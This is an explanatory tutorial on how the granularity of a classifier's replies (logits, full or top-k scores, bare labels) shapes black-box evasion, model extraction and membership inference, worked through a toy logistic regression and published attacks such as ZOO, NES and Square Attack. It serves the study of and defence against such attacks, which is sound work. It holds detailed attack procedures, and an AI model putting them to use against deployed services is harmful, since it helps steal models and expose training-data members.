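# Output granularity: what attackers can do with full scores, top-k scores or labels alone

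## What a model's reply can contain, from full scores to a bare label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into "spam" and "not spam", or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Many companies keep their classifiers on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer sends an input and gets a reply, and the two together make up a query. Someone who can send queries but cannot see the model's weights (its internal numbers) or its training data has query access, which security researchers also call black-box access.

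Output granularity is how much detail a model's reply contains. Given a photograph, one service may return a probability for every class, another the five most likely classes, and a third only the label "cat". Customers often want the probabilities. A fraud investigator, for example, will treat a 51% verdict differently from a 99% one. Attackers want the probabilities too, because replies are usually their main source of information about the model.

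### From logits to a label

A neural network classifier first computes one raw number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z1 to zK, the first class gets

p1 = exp(z1) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + … + exp(zK))

and the other classes follow the same pattern. The number p1 is the confidence score of class 1, and the scores of all classes together form the confidence vector. A top-k output keeps only the k highest scores and the names of their classes. A label (or hard label) is the name of the top class without any score. Ties are rare but need a rule, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, give the label to whichever tied class comes first in the list.

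With two classes, one score is enough, because the other is whatever remains up to 1. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), then does the work of softmax. A model that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a sigmoid to the sum is a logistic regression. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that all the machine learning services they reviewed supported this model type. Here is one small enough to check by hand, with two inputs x1 and x2:

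h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5)

At x = (1, 1), the logit is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the score for "positive" is sigmoid(2), about 0.8808. The provider can return this result in several forms. The last column of the table gives the range of logits that would have produced the same reply.

| Form of the reply | Reply at (1, 1) | Logits that fit the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 2 |
| Score, four decimals | 0.8808 | about 1.9996 to 2.0005 |
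| Score, two decimals | 0.88 | about 1.95 to 2.04 |
| Score, one decimal | 0.9 | about 1.73 to 2.94 |
| Label | "positive" | anything above 0 |

In this example, an unrounded score p carries the same information as the logit, because ln(p / (1 − p)) recovers the logit's value of 2. With softmax over several classes, the confidence vector determines only the differences between the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged.

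The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. For h it is the straight line 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 5, where the logit is 0 and the score is 0.5. The point (1, 1) is 2/5 = 0.4 away from that line. A score gives some idea of how far an input is from the boundary, while a label only shows which side it is on.

### Three attacks on a deployed model

In evasion, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists work on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. Against h, moving from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.67) lowers the logit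 to −0.07 and flips the label to "negative". A reader who knows the weights, 3 and 4, can find this change easily, but an attacker with only query access has to find the direction by trial. A small first step from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1) lowers the score from 0.8808 to 0.8455, so an attacker who gets scores knows at once that the step helped, while one who gets only labels sees "positive" both times.

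Extraction means building a copy of the model, or recovering its weights, from its replies. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers by how close a copy they want. Some only need a copy that does the task well. Others want fidelity, which means the copy agrees with the original even where the original is wrong. The most demanding want a functionally equivalent model, whose output matches the original's on every possible input. The attacker may want to steal a model that was expensive to train, or to prepare another attack. A copy can serve as a surrogate model, which the attacker holds locally and uses as a stand-in for the target, with no query charges and full sight of the weights. For h, the secret is the three numbers 3, 4 and −5.

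Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in the training data. This alone can do harm. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, explain why the attack is possible. Large models have enough capacity to memorise, and training runs over the same records tens or hundreds of times, so a model tends to give the true class a higher score on training records than on new ones. Suppose the true class of (1, 1) is "positive". An attacker with the score can compute the model's loss on the record, −ln(0.8808) or about 0.13, and compare it with the loss on other records. An attacker with only the label learns from that query just that the model was right, which is also the case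 for many records that were not in its training data.

Score-based attacks need confidence scores or logits, while label-only attacks, which papers on evasion usually call decision-based, need only the predicted label.

### Why the levels form an order

For extraction, Jagielski and colleagues list five kinds of reply: the label, the label with its score, the top-k scores, the scores of all classes, and the logits. Chen and colleagues repeat the list and add that the logits leak the most and the label the least. This is because a client can compute each less detailed reply from a more detailed one. Applying softmax to the logits gives the scores of all classes, the k largest of these are the top-k scores, and the class with the highest score is the label.

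A label-only attack works against any of these interfaces, because an attacker who receives scores can ignore them. A score-based attack may not work when the provider returns only labels. For membership inference, Hu and colleagues call the label-only attack the most dangerous kind because it needs the least information. Label-only attacks also set a minimum standard for research. A score-based attack that does worse than a label-only attack on the same model, with the same number of queries, is making poor use of the scores.

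A less detailed reply can't be converted back into a more detailed one. For example, the classifier sigmoid(6·x1 + 8·x2 − 10) has the same boundary as h, so the two models give every input the same label, and no number of label queries could tell them apart. A single score query at (1, 1) would, because the second model has a logit of 4 and a score of 0.9820 there, which differs from h's score. Labels from many well-chosen queries can still show where the boundary lies, which is what matters for evasion. The order therefore ranks single replies and doesn't measure how far an attacker can get with thousands of them.

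Rounding complicates the order. The toy classifier's score is 0.51 at (1, 0.51) and 0.49 at (1, 0.49). Both round to 0.5 at one decimal place, but their labels differ, so a rounded score doesn't always reveal the label unless the provider sends it too. Some pairs of replies can't be ordered. With a hundred classes, for example, an exact score for the top class and a coarsely rounded vector of all hundred scores each contain information the other lacks.

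A provider can also deliberately return less detail. Confidence masking defences alter or hide the scores but leave the predicted labels unchanged, or nearly so. Similarly, a language model service can return a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) or only the finished text.

### Real interfaces and the settings researchers drew from them

Detailed replies were normal in 2016. Tramèr and colleagues compared the machine learning services of Amazon, Microsoft, BigML, PredictionIO and Google, and all except PredictionIO returned confidence scores along with the label. BigML gave them to 5 decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. For the toy classifier at (1, 1), BigML's format would give 0.88080 and Amazon's 0.8807970779778824. Deciding whether an e-mail is spam doesn't require 16 digits, and the precision was probably just what the software produced. Even BigML's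 five decimals are enough to place the logit between 1.99998 and 2.00008.

Two years later, image recognition interfaces looked more varied. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) argued that real systems restrict attackers more than research at the time commonly assumed. The usual assumption was that an attacker could send any number of inputs and see the probability of every class. They defined three more restricted settings, each with a commercial example.

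In the query-limited setting, the attacker has a fixed budget of queries. One example was Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which returned a probability but charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes, and k may be as low as 1. Google's Cloud Vision service worked this way in 2018. It returned at most 10 classes out of several thousand, the number changed from query to query, and the scores did not add up to 1, so an attacker could not treat them as probabilities. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores, only a list of k labels with the most likely first, as when Google Photos tagged a user's pictures, or a single bare label when k = 1.

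The five kinds of reply that Jagielski and colleagues list do not include a ranked list of labels without scores. Such a list contains less information than the top-k scores for the same k, but more than a single label, because an attacker can see a class move from fifth place to second.

The query-limited setting restricts how many replies the attacker gets, not what each reply contains. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research). They collected 164 black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target interactively before the final attempt, what the interface returns, the quality of the data the attacker starts with, and the quantity of that data.

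They divide what the interface returns into three levels. With hard-label feedback, the attacker gets only the predicted class, as from a face recognition tool that answers "match" or "no match". Top-k feedback gives scores for some of the classes, from one up to all but one. Even k = 1 gives more than a hard label, because it includes the winning class's score. The third level is the complete confidence vector, with a score for every class, which is practical when there are few classes. Cloud Vision drew on tens of thousands of possible labels, and honest users would have had little use for a score on each. Hu and colleagues had arrived at the same three levels for membership inference two years earlier.

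Feedback is worth treating separately from the other dimensions because each can vary independently. Clarifai's detector gave a full score but charged for each query. A phone that reports only a match may let its owner query it for hours for free. A malware author who cannot access the victim's detector beforehand gets no feedback, and has to craft the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Suya and colleagues treat the number of queries as a practical constraint on interactive access, which may come from rate limits, fees or the fear of discovery. The attacker's own data is another separate dimension. It may come from the same distribution as the training data, partly overlap with it, or have nothing in common with it, and there may or may not be enough of it to train a decent surrogate.

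These resources can partly replace one another. An attacker who gets coarse replies may compensate with more queries or a better surrogate, so a comparison of two attacks shows the value of scores only if everything else is equal, and often it isn't. Suya and colleagues found papers whose attacks beat older ones that had been given fewer resources. In one case they gave the older attack surrogate models too, and the paper's claim to be better no longer held.

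When Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks, they found dozens that assume the complete score vector or the bare label, but only one, by Ilyas and colleagues, that was explicitly designed for top-k scores. Yet Suya and colleagues consider top-k scores the most likely output of a deployed classifier. Clarifai's models, for instance, returned scores for at most 200 classes. Suya and colleagues built a second top-k attack, but a label-only attack mostly outperformed it.

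NIST's taxonomy covers the distinction much more briefly. In the March 2025 edition, which NIST still lists as final, with minor corrections, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Query access is one of six capabilities, and its definition lists "labels or model confidences" together as things an attacker might receive. The knowledge scale runs from white-box through gray-box to black-box, based on what the attacker knows about the model's design and training data.

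One level further down, Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion into score-based and decision-based attacks, with no class for top-k scores in between. Under membership inference, they mention label-only attacks in a single sentence, as a stricter setting. They sort extraction attacks by technique (algebra, learning, or physical side channels such as electromagnetic emissions). The countermeasures they name for extraction are limiting queries, detecting suspicious queries and using sturdier architectures, but not reducing the detail of the reply.

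## How an attacker rebuilds a score from rounded scores or labels

A label or a rounded score stays the same over a whole region of inputs and changes abruptly at the region's edge. Inside the region, one reply gives only a range for the hidden score. At the edge, the attacker knows the score almost exactly, because the reply can only change where the score crosses a known threshold. For the label of a two-class model the threshold is 0.5, and for a reply that changes from 0.88 to 0.89 it is 0.885. An attacker who can choose inputs therefore looks for edges, and each one takes few queries to find.

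### Bisection on labels

The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels. For the toy classifier h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5), these could be (1, 1), which is "positive", and (0, 1), which has a logit of −1 and is "negative". The label changes somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (0.5, 1), and gets "positive", so the change must lie between x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. The next midpoint, (0.25, 1), is "negative", so the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the range, so 10 queries reduce its length from 1 to 1/1024. Here that leaves the range from 0.3330 to 0.3340, which contains the true crossing at 1/3. Ten more queries would reduce the length to about a millionth.

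Each bisection finds only one crossing, along the segment the attacker chose. From (1, 1), the boundary is 2/3 away along x1 and 1/2 away along x2, but the shortest distance d is 2/5 = 0.4. If the boundary is straight, the attacker can calculate d from the two crossings, because 1/d² = 1/(2/3)² + 1/(1/2)² = 6.25. With n input features, this takes n bisections.

### Distance as a stand-in for confidence

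In logistic regression, the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of its logit divided by the length of the weight vector w. For h, the length of w = (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the logit of 2 at (1, 1) gives the distance of 0.4. The length of w is the same for every input, so inputs have the same order whether ranked by distance or by confidence. For example, the point (1, 0.75) has a distance of 0.2 and a score of 0.7311, and ranks below (1, 1) on both. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this relation between distance and logit.

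An attack that only compares the model's confidence on two inputs can use distances instead of scores. If the attack uses a cutoff, such as "treat everything above 0.9 as a member", the attacker has to find a new cutoff in units of distance, for instance on a surrogate model. The attacker can't convert a distance to a score without knowing the length of w. One exact score away from the boundary is enough to calculate that length. For example, if the logit at (1, 1) is 2 and the distance is 0.4, the length is 2 / 0.4 = 5.

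### Recovering a linear classifier from labels

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned these line searches into an attack on any linear classifier with continuous features. Their attacker could be a spammer who knows which features a filter uses, can test messages against it, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The filter blocks a message x if w·x, the weighted sum of its features, is above a threshold T. For h, T is 5, and "positive" means blocked. The algorithm has four steps:

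1. Starting from the positive input, change the features one at a time to their values in the negative input until the label flips. The feature changed last must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign. Going from (1, 1) towards (0, 0), the label flips at (0, 1), so x1 has a positive weight.
2. Set that weight to 1. Multiplying all weights and T by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the attacker can choose the unit freely.
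3. Bisect along the same feature to reach the boundary, here at (1/3, 1), and then step back by 1 into the negative side, to (−2/3, 1). At this point w·x is almost exactly 1 short of T.
4. Change each remaining feature in growing steps until the label flips, and bisect to find the exact change needed. Since that change makes up a shortfall of 1, the weight is 1 divided by it. For h, x2 has to rise by 0.75, so its weight is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

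The boundary point (1/3, 1) also gives T = 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3. The attacker now has the weights 1 and 4/3 and the threshold 5/3. These are the true values divided by 3, so the copy gives every input the same label as h. The first step takes at most one query per feature. After that, the number of queries per weight grows only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the weights. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries for their linear models as they did with exact scores.

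A spammer wants the weights to find the lowest-cost disguise that gets a message past the filter. Lowd and Meek define a disguise's cost as a weighted sum of the changes to the message. With a linear filter, the lowest-cost disguise changes only one feature, the one with the highest filter weight relative to the cost of changing it. If both features of h cost the same to change, that feature is x2.

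The algorithm works only if the attacker can set a feature to any value. Many spam filters only check whether a word is present, so there is nothing to bisect between "present" and "absent". Lowd and Meek proved that, with such features, even finding out whether a given word can ever flip the label is NP-complete, a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Even so, when every changed word counts equally, a second algorithm finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack doesn't work with more than two classes, and that it fails if the service converts raw inputs into features itself, because the attacker can then no longer vary one feature at a time.

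### Counting noisy copies

The attacker can also estimate the distance from x to the decision boundary without any search. They send many copies of x, each with fresh random noise added, and measure the share p that keep the original label. When x is far from the boundary, p is close to 1, and it falls as x gets closer because more of the copies cross to the other side.

For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the relation is exact. The noise shifts the logit by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ times the length of w, and the label flips if the shift is large enough to change the logit's sign. This gives

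p = Φ(d/σ), and so d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.4, the share is Φ(1), so about 84% of the copies stay "positive", and the attacker can work back from 84% to a distance of 0.4. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the same formula in terms of the error rate. If noise of σ = 0.1 makes a linear model err on 1% of the copies, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

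The formula doesn't contain the number of features, so adding noise can take fewer queries than bisection when there are many features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and ten bisection queries along each would add up to more than 30,000. With 300 noisy copies, an attacker on a linear model with d = σ = 0.4 would get the distance with a standard error of about 0.035. The attacker can also send all the copies in one batch, whereas each bisection query depends on the previous reply.

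Noise is a poor choice when the attacker needs precision, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies. Reducing the standard error in this example to 0.001 would take about 365,000 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues saw the same trade-off on image classifiers when they compared noise with a search that moves along the boundary towards x. Noise gave the better membership attack below about 300 queries, and the search did better with large query budgets.

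The attacker also has to choose a suitable σ. With σ = 0.1 at (1, 1), only about one copy in 32,000 would change label, so a few hundred queries would show only that the boundary isn't very close. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned σ on a surrogate model. For binary features, they flipped each one at random with a small probability, so this estimator also works where bisection isn't possible.

If the service returns a ranked list of k labels, each noisy copy of the image can provide more than a yes or no. Ilyas and colleagues scored each copy as k minus the rank of the target class, so second place in a list of five scored three. They averaged the scores over the copies and used the average in place of the missing probability to estimate which way to change the image.

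### Every rounding threshold is another edge

Rounding to two decimals replaces one edge with a hundred. The reply changes at scores of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and the attacker can bisect to any of these changes in the same way as to a change of label. At the edge between 0.88 and 0.89, the score is 0.885, so the logit is ln(0.885/0.115), which gives

w·x + b = 2.0407

where b is the constant term, −5 for h. An attacker who simply treats the reply 0.88 at (1, 1) as exact would calculate a logit of 1.992 instead of 2. The equation at the edge doesn't have this rounding error, and its precision depends only on how long the attacker keeps bisecting.

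Three such equations are enough to recover the toy classifier. Suppose the attacker searches along three segments of length 1 and finds these edges:

| Search between | Change in the reply | Edge found at | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 0.88 to 0.89 | (1.0136, 1) | 1.0136·w1 + w2 + b = 2.0407 |
| (0, 1) and (0, 2) | 0.88 to 0.89 | (0, 1.7602) | 1.7602·w2 + b = 2.0407 |
| (−1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.11 to 0.12 | (−0.3469, 1) | −0.3469·w1 + w2 + b = −2.0407 |

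Subtracting the third equation from the first leaves 1.3605·w1 = 4.0814, so w1 = 3.00, and then w2 = 4.00 and b = −5.00. The three edges can't all belong to the same threshold, because all points that a linear model scores at 0.885 lie on one line, and three points on one line don't determine three unknowns. Choosing thresholds that are far apart also reduces the effect of a small error in locating an edge.

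Each of these searches takes 14 queries to locate the edge to within 0.0001, or 42 in total, plus a few to find the endpoints. With unrounded scores, three queries would be enough. Each further decimal place adds about log2(10), or 3.3, queries per search. Rounding therefore multiplies the number of queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants.

Some interfaces let the client change the threshold instead of the input. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that reveal only whether the hidden score reaches a threshold the client chooses. An attacker who keeps the input fixed at (1, 1) and asks about thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on would know after ten replies that the score lies between 0.8799 and 0.8809. Clients can ask such questions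 of language model services that let them add a constant to a token's logit.

Plaud and colleagues focus on what a client can learn from a single question per input, which is too little to recover any individual score. If the client picks each threshold at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a "yes" equals the score, so the share of "yes" replies over many inputs estimates the average score. They use related methods to check a model's calibration, meaning whether events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. This check needs more data than one that uses the scores directly. With N inputs, their bound on the squared error shrinks like N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the scores are visible.

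### What labels leave open, and how many an attacker needs

Some properties of a model don't affect its labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same function of the input to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. Adding a common function leaves softmax scores unchanged too, so an attacker who sees only labels loses nothing in that case. The attacker does lose the scale of the logits, which affects scores. For example, h and its doubled version, sigmoid(6·x1 + 8·x2 − 10), give the same labels but different scores.

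Even heavily rounded scores let an attacker recover the scale. In h, the lines where the score is 0.5 and 0.885 are 2.0407/5, or about 0.41, apart. In the doubled version, they are only 0.20 apart. An attacker can measure this gap if the rounded scores show both lines, but labels show only the 0.5 line.

Counting the possible sequences of labels gives a minimum number of queries for recovering a model. With C classes, q replies can form at most C^q different sequences, and an attacker can't distinguish more models than there are sequences, so each label provides at most log2(C) bits of information. This limit holds even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies. One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied sorted census records into five classes and had 530 parameters. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the model contains 16,960 bits. A five-class label provides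 at most 2.32 bits, so recovering the whole model would take at least about 7,300 labels. With full scores, Tramèr and colleagues copied the model's behaviour with 530 queries.

The figure of 7,300 labels is for an exact copy of every parameter. An attacker who is content with 10 bits per parameter needs at least about 2,300. But a label carries its full 2.32 bits only if all five answers are equally likely given what the attacker already knows. If an attacker can predict a two-class model's label with 99% certainty, that label carries only about 0.08 bits. A query at the midpoint of a bisection gives a full bit, the most a two-class label can carry, when the edge is equally likely to lie in either half. A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits.

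### Where the reasoning weakens for deep networks

Bisection finds a crossing between any two inputs that a classifier labels differently, and where the rounded score changes from 0.88 to 0.89, the exact score is 0.885 for a deep network as well as for a logistic regression. Working out the rest of the model from a few such points is harder for a deep network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As Ito and colleagues explain, such a network divides the input space into cells and behaves inside each cell like a linear model with its own weights and constant. The boundary is flat within a cell and can bend where it enters the next. A line search of the kind Lowd and Meek used may pass through many cells, so its result no longer describes one set of weights.

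The link between distance and confidence also becomes looser, since a network's scores can rise steeply around one input and slowly around another. Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed that the link carries over to deep networks, citing earlier work that found networks to be close to linear near the data. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, using 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They ranked test images by distance to the boundary and by logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Because the exact distance is intractable to compute for deep networks, they estimated it with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point.

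Ngnawé and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For 30 of the 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A value of 0.7 means that about 85% of image pairs are in the same order in both rankings, which is good enough for many attacks. The other two models reached only 0.28 and 0.43, and both came from training methods designed to push the boundary away from the data. The researchers also caution that distances may not mean much in models without such training, where practically every image is close to the boundary.

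Noisy copies have a related problem, because a label that flips easily may mean either that the margin is narrow or that the logits change a lot around that input. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a small change to the input can flip the label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the resulting shift in the logits. An attacker who sees only labels doesn't know the length of that shift. In a linear model, a given amount of noise moves the logit by a similar amount everywhere, so the problem doesn't arise.

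The formula d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) gives a fairly good rough estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues compared it with the nearest errors they could find for several image classifiers, and most test images fell close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained model deviated most, with a boundary further away than the formula predicted from its error rate in noise.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that no change smaller than the formula's distance, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), can flip the majority vote over noisy copies of an input. The guarantee also covers a two-class linear classifier, because the classifier always agrees with its majority vote. It doesn't cover a deep network, which can have an error much closer to the input, in a region so small that random noise hardly ever hits it. Ford and colleagues found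 such an error near a photograph of a panda. The network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which put the predicted boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

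## Evasion with full or top-k scores

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how steeply the score changes with each input feature. These slopes form the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. In the toy classifier h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5), each slope is the feature's weight times p·(1 − p), where p is the score. At (1, 1), where p = 0.8808, the slopes are 0.315 for x1 and 0.420 for x2. To reach the decision boundary with the smallest change, the attacker lowers x1 and x2 in the ratio 3 to 4.

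An attacker with only query access can't calculate the gradient, but can estimate it by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published three influential attacks that use scores in place of the gradient, and tested them on image classifiers of the time, such as Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes. Each attack needed far fewer queries than the one before, so the early query counts are mainly of historical interest.

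### From half a million queries per step to one

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the slopes one feature at a time. The name is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function by looking only at its values. For feature i, the attacker sends two inputs, one with the feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

slope along feature i ≈ (f(x + s·e_i) − f(x − s·e_i)) / (2s)

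Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, s is the step size, and e_i is a vector that changes only feature i. ZOO used s = 0.0001. For x1 in the toy classifier, the two scores are 0.880829 and 0.880766, and dividing their difference by 0.0002 gives the correct slope of 0.315.

An Inception-v3 input image has 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 features, so estimating a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradient steps. ZOO therefore estimated slopes for only 128 randomly chosen features per round and changed only those. It also searched for the change at a low resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarged it to fit the image.

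ZOO made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 1,500 rounds per image, or about 384,000 queries. The targeted test on this network used one image, a bagel that the network classified correctly with 97.0% confidence. The target label, "grand piano", started at 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, which would have cost over $9,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand.

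Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n random directions u_1 to u_n, each with normally distributed components, and tests the score a short way along each direction and its opposite:

gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) · the sum over i of (f(x + σ·u_i) − f(x − σ·u_i)) · u_i

Each difference measures how much the score rises along one direction, and directions with a larger effect get more weight in the sum. If the attacker on the toy classifier draws the directions (1, −0.5) and (0.6, 1.4), the slopes along them are 0.105 and 0.777, and the weighted average is about (0.29, 0.52). The true gradient is (0.315, 0.420), so two random directions already give a usable estimate.

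For Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per estimate. These can capture only a small part of a gradient with 268,203 components, but a rough direction is enough to make progress, and the attacker can take many more steps. At each step they moved every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and kept each pixel within 0.05 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. They attacked 1,000 images with randomly chosen target classes and succeeded on 99.2%, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that methods like ZOO needed 100 to 1,000 times as many. They didn't compare the two directly, because ZOO limits the total size of the change and their attack limits the change to each pixel.

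*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image. In each round it picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour inside it up or down by the maximum allowed amount. It then sends one query and keeps the new square only if the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes has shrunk. Each square covers about 5% of the image at first, and later squares are smaller.

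The same procedure works on the toy classifier. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.3 and starts the search at (1.3, 0.7), where the score is 0.85. Raising x2 to 1.3 increases the score to 0.98, so the attacker rejects that change. Lowering x1 to 0.7 instead reduces the score to 0.48, which changes the label to "negative".

With the same limit of 0.05 per pixel, untargeted Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.7% of images, with a median of 24 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were usually enough. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 all succeeded, with a median of 2,859 queries. Square Attack was less reliable when Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead, failing on 33.5% of targeted attempts, a higher rate than either of the two older attacks in the comparison.

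### Rounded scores call for larger steps

ZOO's tiny steps work only if the scores have many decimals. At (1, 1), a step of 0.0001 in x1 changes the score by only about 0.00003, so an attacker who gets four decimals sees 0.8808 both times and calculates a slope of zero instead of the true 0.315. The table shows what happens at two decimals with larger steps in x1.

| Step in x1 | Replies compared | Slope from the replies | Slope from exact scores |
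|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 up | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 up | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.281 |
| 0.1 up and 0.1 down | 0.91 and 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.317 |
| 1 up | 0.88 and 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.113 |

A step of 0.001 produces no visible change, while a step of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.30. The result in the second row is partly luck, because rounding happened to offset the error caused by the score curve flattening as it rises. Rounding to two decimals shifts each reply by up to 0.005, so a two-sided estimate with step s can be off by up to 0.005/s. This is 0.05 for a step of 0.1 but 50 for ZOO's step of 0.0001. Very large steps also fail, as in the last row, but because they give the average slope over a long stretch of the curve.

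An approximate slope is often good enough. Moving x2 by 0.1 in each direction gives replies of 0.92 and 0.83, and so a slope of 0.45. The estimated gradient is (0.30, 0.45), which is about 3 degrees off the true direction. An attack that uses only the signs of the slopes, as the NES attack does, would take the same step as with exact scores.

Changing many pixels together also helps. For the same step size per value, changing all 268,203 pixel values in a random direction typically moves the score about 500 times as much as changing one, because the typical effect grows with the square root of the number of values changed. Square Attack depends only on which of two scores is lower, so scores rounded to one decimal (0.8, 1.0 and 0.5) would have led to the same decisions in the toy example.

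Rounding hinders the attacker more where the model is very confident. At (2, 2), the toy classifier's score of 0.9999 is returned as 1.00, and the attacker would have to lower x1 by about 1.24 before the reply changed to 0.99. The effect of rounding also depends heavily on which numbers the attack compares. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that, when logits are coarsely rounded, the output often doesn't change at all for attacks that follow a single class, while attacks that compare two classes still work well.

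### When the target class isn't in the reply

Hiding the scores of low-ranked classes does little to stop untargeted attacks. The true class stays at the top until the attack succeeds, so its score is visible even when k = 1. Suya and colleagues point out that most full-score attacks therefore work on a top-k interface without changes.

Targeted attacks are harder. For the bagel picture, the five highest-ranked classes were "bagel", "guillotine", "pretzel", "Granny Smith" and "dough", and "dough" scored 0.01%. A service that returned the top five would not have included a score for the target, "grand piano". The attacker could have doubled or halved that score without seeing any difference. ZOO, NES and Square Attack all start from the original image, so none of them would have had a target score to measure.

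An attacker who doesn't mind which wrong label the model gives can choose a target from the classes that are already in the reply, as *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) proposes for cloud services. For an arbitrary target, Ilyas and colleagues reversed the direction of the search. Their partial-information attack starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually turns it into the original image:

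1. Take a photograph that the model assigns to the target class, and move each pixel to within 0.5 of its value in the original image.
2. Use NES to estimate which changes raise the target's score, and take a step in that direction.
3. If the target drops out of the top k, try a smaller step. If even a very small step fails, loosen the pixel limit a little and tighten it more slowly from then on.
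4. Tighten the pixel limit and go back to step 2, until every pixel is within 0.05 of the original and the target is the top class.

The target class's score is always visible, so NES can always use it to estimate a gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, k = 1, where the target class has to stay in first place throughout. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. That is 4.3 times as many as with full scores, but far fewer than the 2.7 million of their label-only version.

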